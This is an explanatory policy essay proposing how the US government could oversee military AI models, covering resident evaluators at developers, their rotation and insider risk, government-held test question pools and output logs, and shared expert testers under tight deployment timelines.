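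The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside the companies that develop AI. They would be more independent than private auditors in who appoints and pays them, provided they did not work for the office that wanted to buy the model. They could also learn what the Pentagon's tests cannot reveal, such as which safety tests a developer abandoned or what its staff said about a weakness before release.

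These evaluators would work at the developer's offices, but the most revealing failures may happen on a classified network. The government would need a cleared colleague with access to that network to examine those failures. If an intelligence office found that a new version of the model left source warnings out of its summaries, that colleague could ask the resident evaluator whether the developer had changed how it trained the model to write them. The two would need a secure way to talk without going through the company's sales team.

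Resident evaluators can also become too close to the company. They would see its staff every day, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a job there, like the patent examiners who favoured their future employers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants after seven years at most, which would be far too long in AI. Terms of one or two years would limit friendships, but they should overlap because a new evaluator might need several months to understand a company's methods.

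Developers can also reasonably object that evaluators would see trade secrets and could later take them to a competitor. Evaluators would be a new source of insider risk, and a foreign intelligence service would be interested in anyone able to look inside several leading companies. The government could let evaluators read records and run tests without letting them copy model weights, but it would have to vet and monitor them as strictly as it does the vendor's engineers.

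### Government-held tests and logs

An agency can keep its own test questions and a sample of its model's real output without waiting for Congress. Government custody of the logs already protects them from tampering by an engineer, and it would also let an evaluator from outside the office check the work without asking the vendor for evidence.

Test questions lose their value once the vendor has seen them, because it can train the next model to answer them. A government team could hold 1,000 questions, use 200 at random for each new version, and retire any it had to show the vendor to get a fault fixed. If the model changed every three months and the team retired 40 questions after each version, it would have to write 160 replacements a year.

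Keeping real output requires more care because stored prompts are so revealing. An office that saved a random 1% of 10,000 daily prompts would have 9,000 in one place after 90 days, a tempting target for an insider. It could reduce the risk by letting evaluators read the sample only in a secure room and by deleting each prompt after 90 days.

The most serious objection to all of these proposals is probably that experts are scarce and the government cannot match what AI companies pay. Sharing testers between offices would help. Suppose 20 offices each need ten days of expert testing for every new version, and there are four new versions a year. Four full-time people could do those 800 days of work, whereas giving each office its own tester would mean hiring 20. The four would know each office's work less well, so an analyst from the office would have to help them judge the answers. They could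 work for a non-profit research centre like the Institute for Defense Analyses, which can offer careers outside both the Pentagon and the vendors.

Commanders also worry about delay, especially since Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Ten days of testing would fit within that limit if the testers started promptly. The office can usually keep using the old version during testing, so it loses only ten days of improvement. The loss is greater when the new version fixes a dangerous fault or the office has no working model. In those cases a commander could install the new version before testing is complete, as long as someone records a deadline for finishing the tests.
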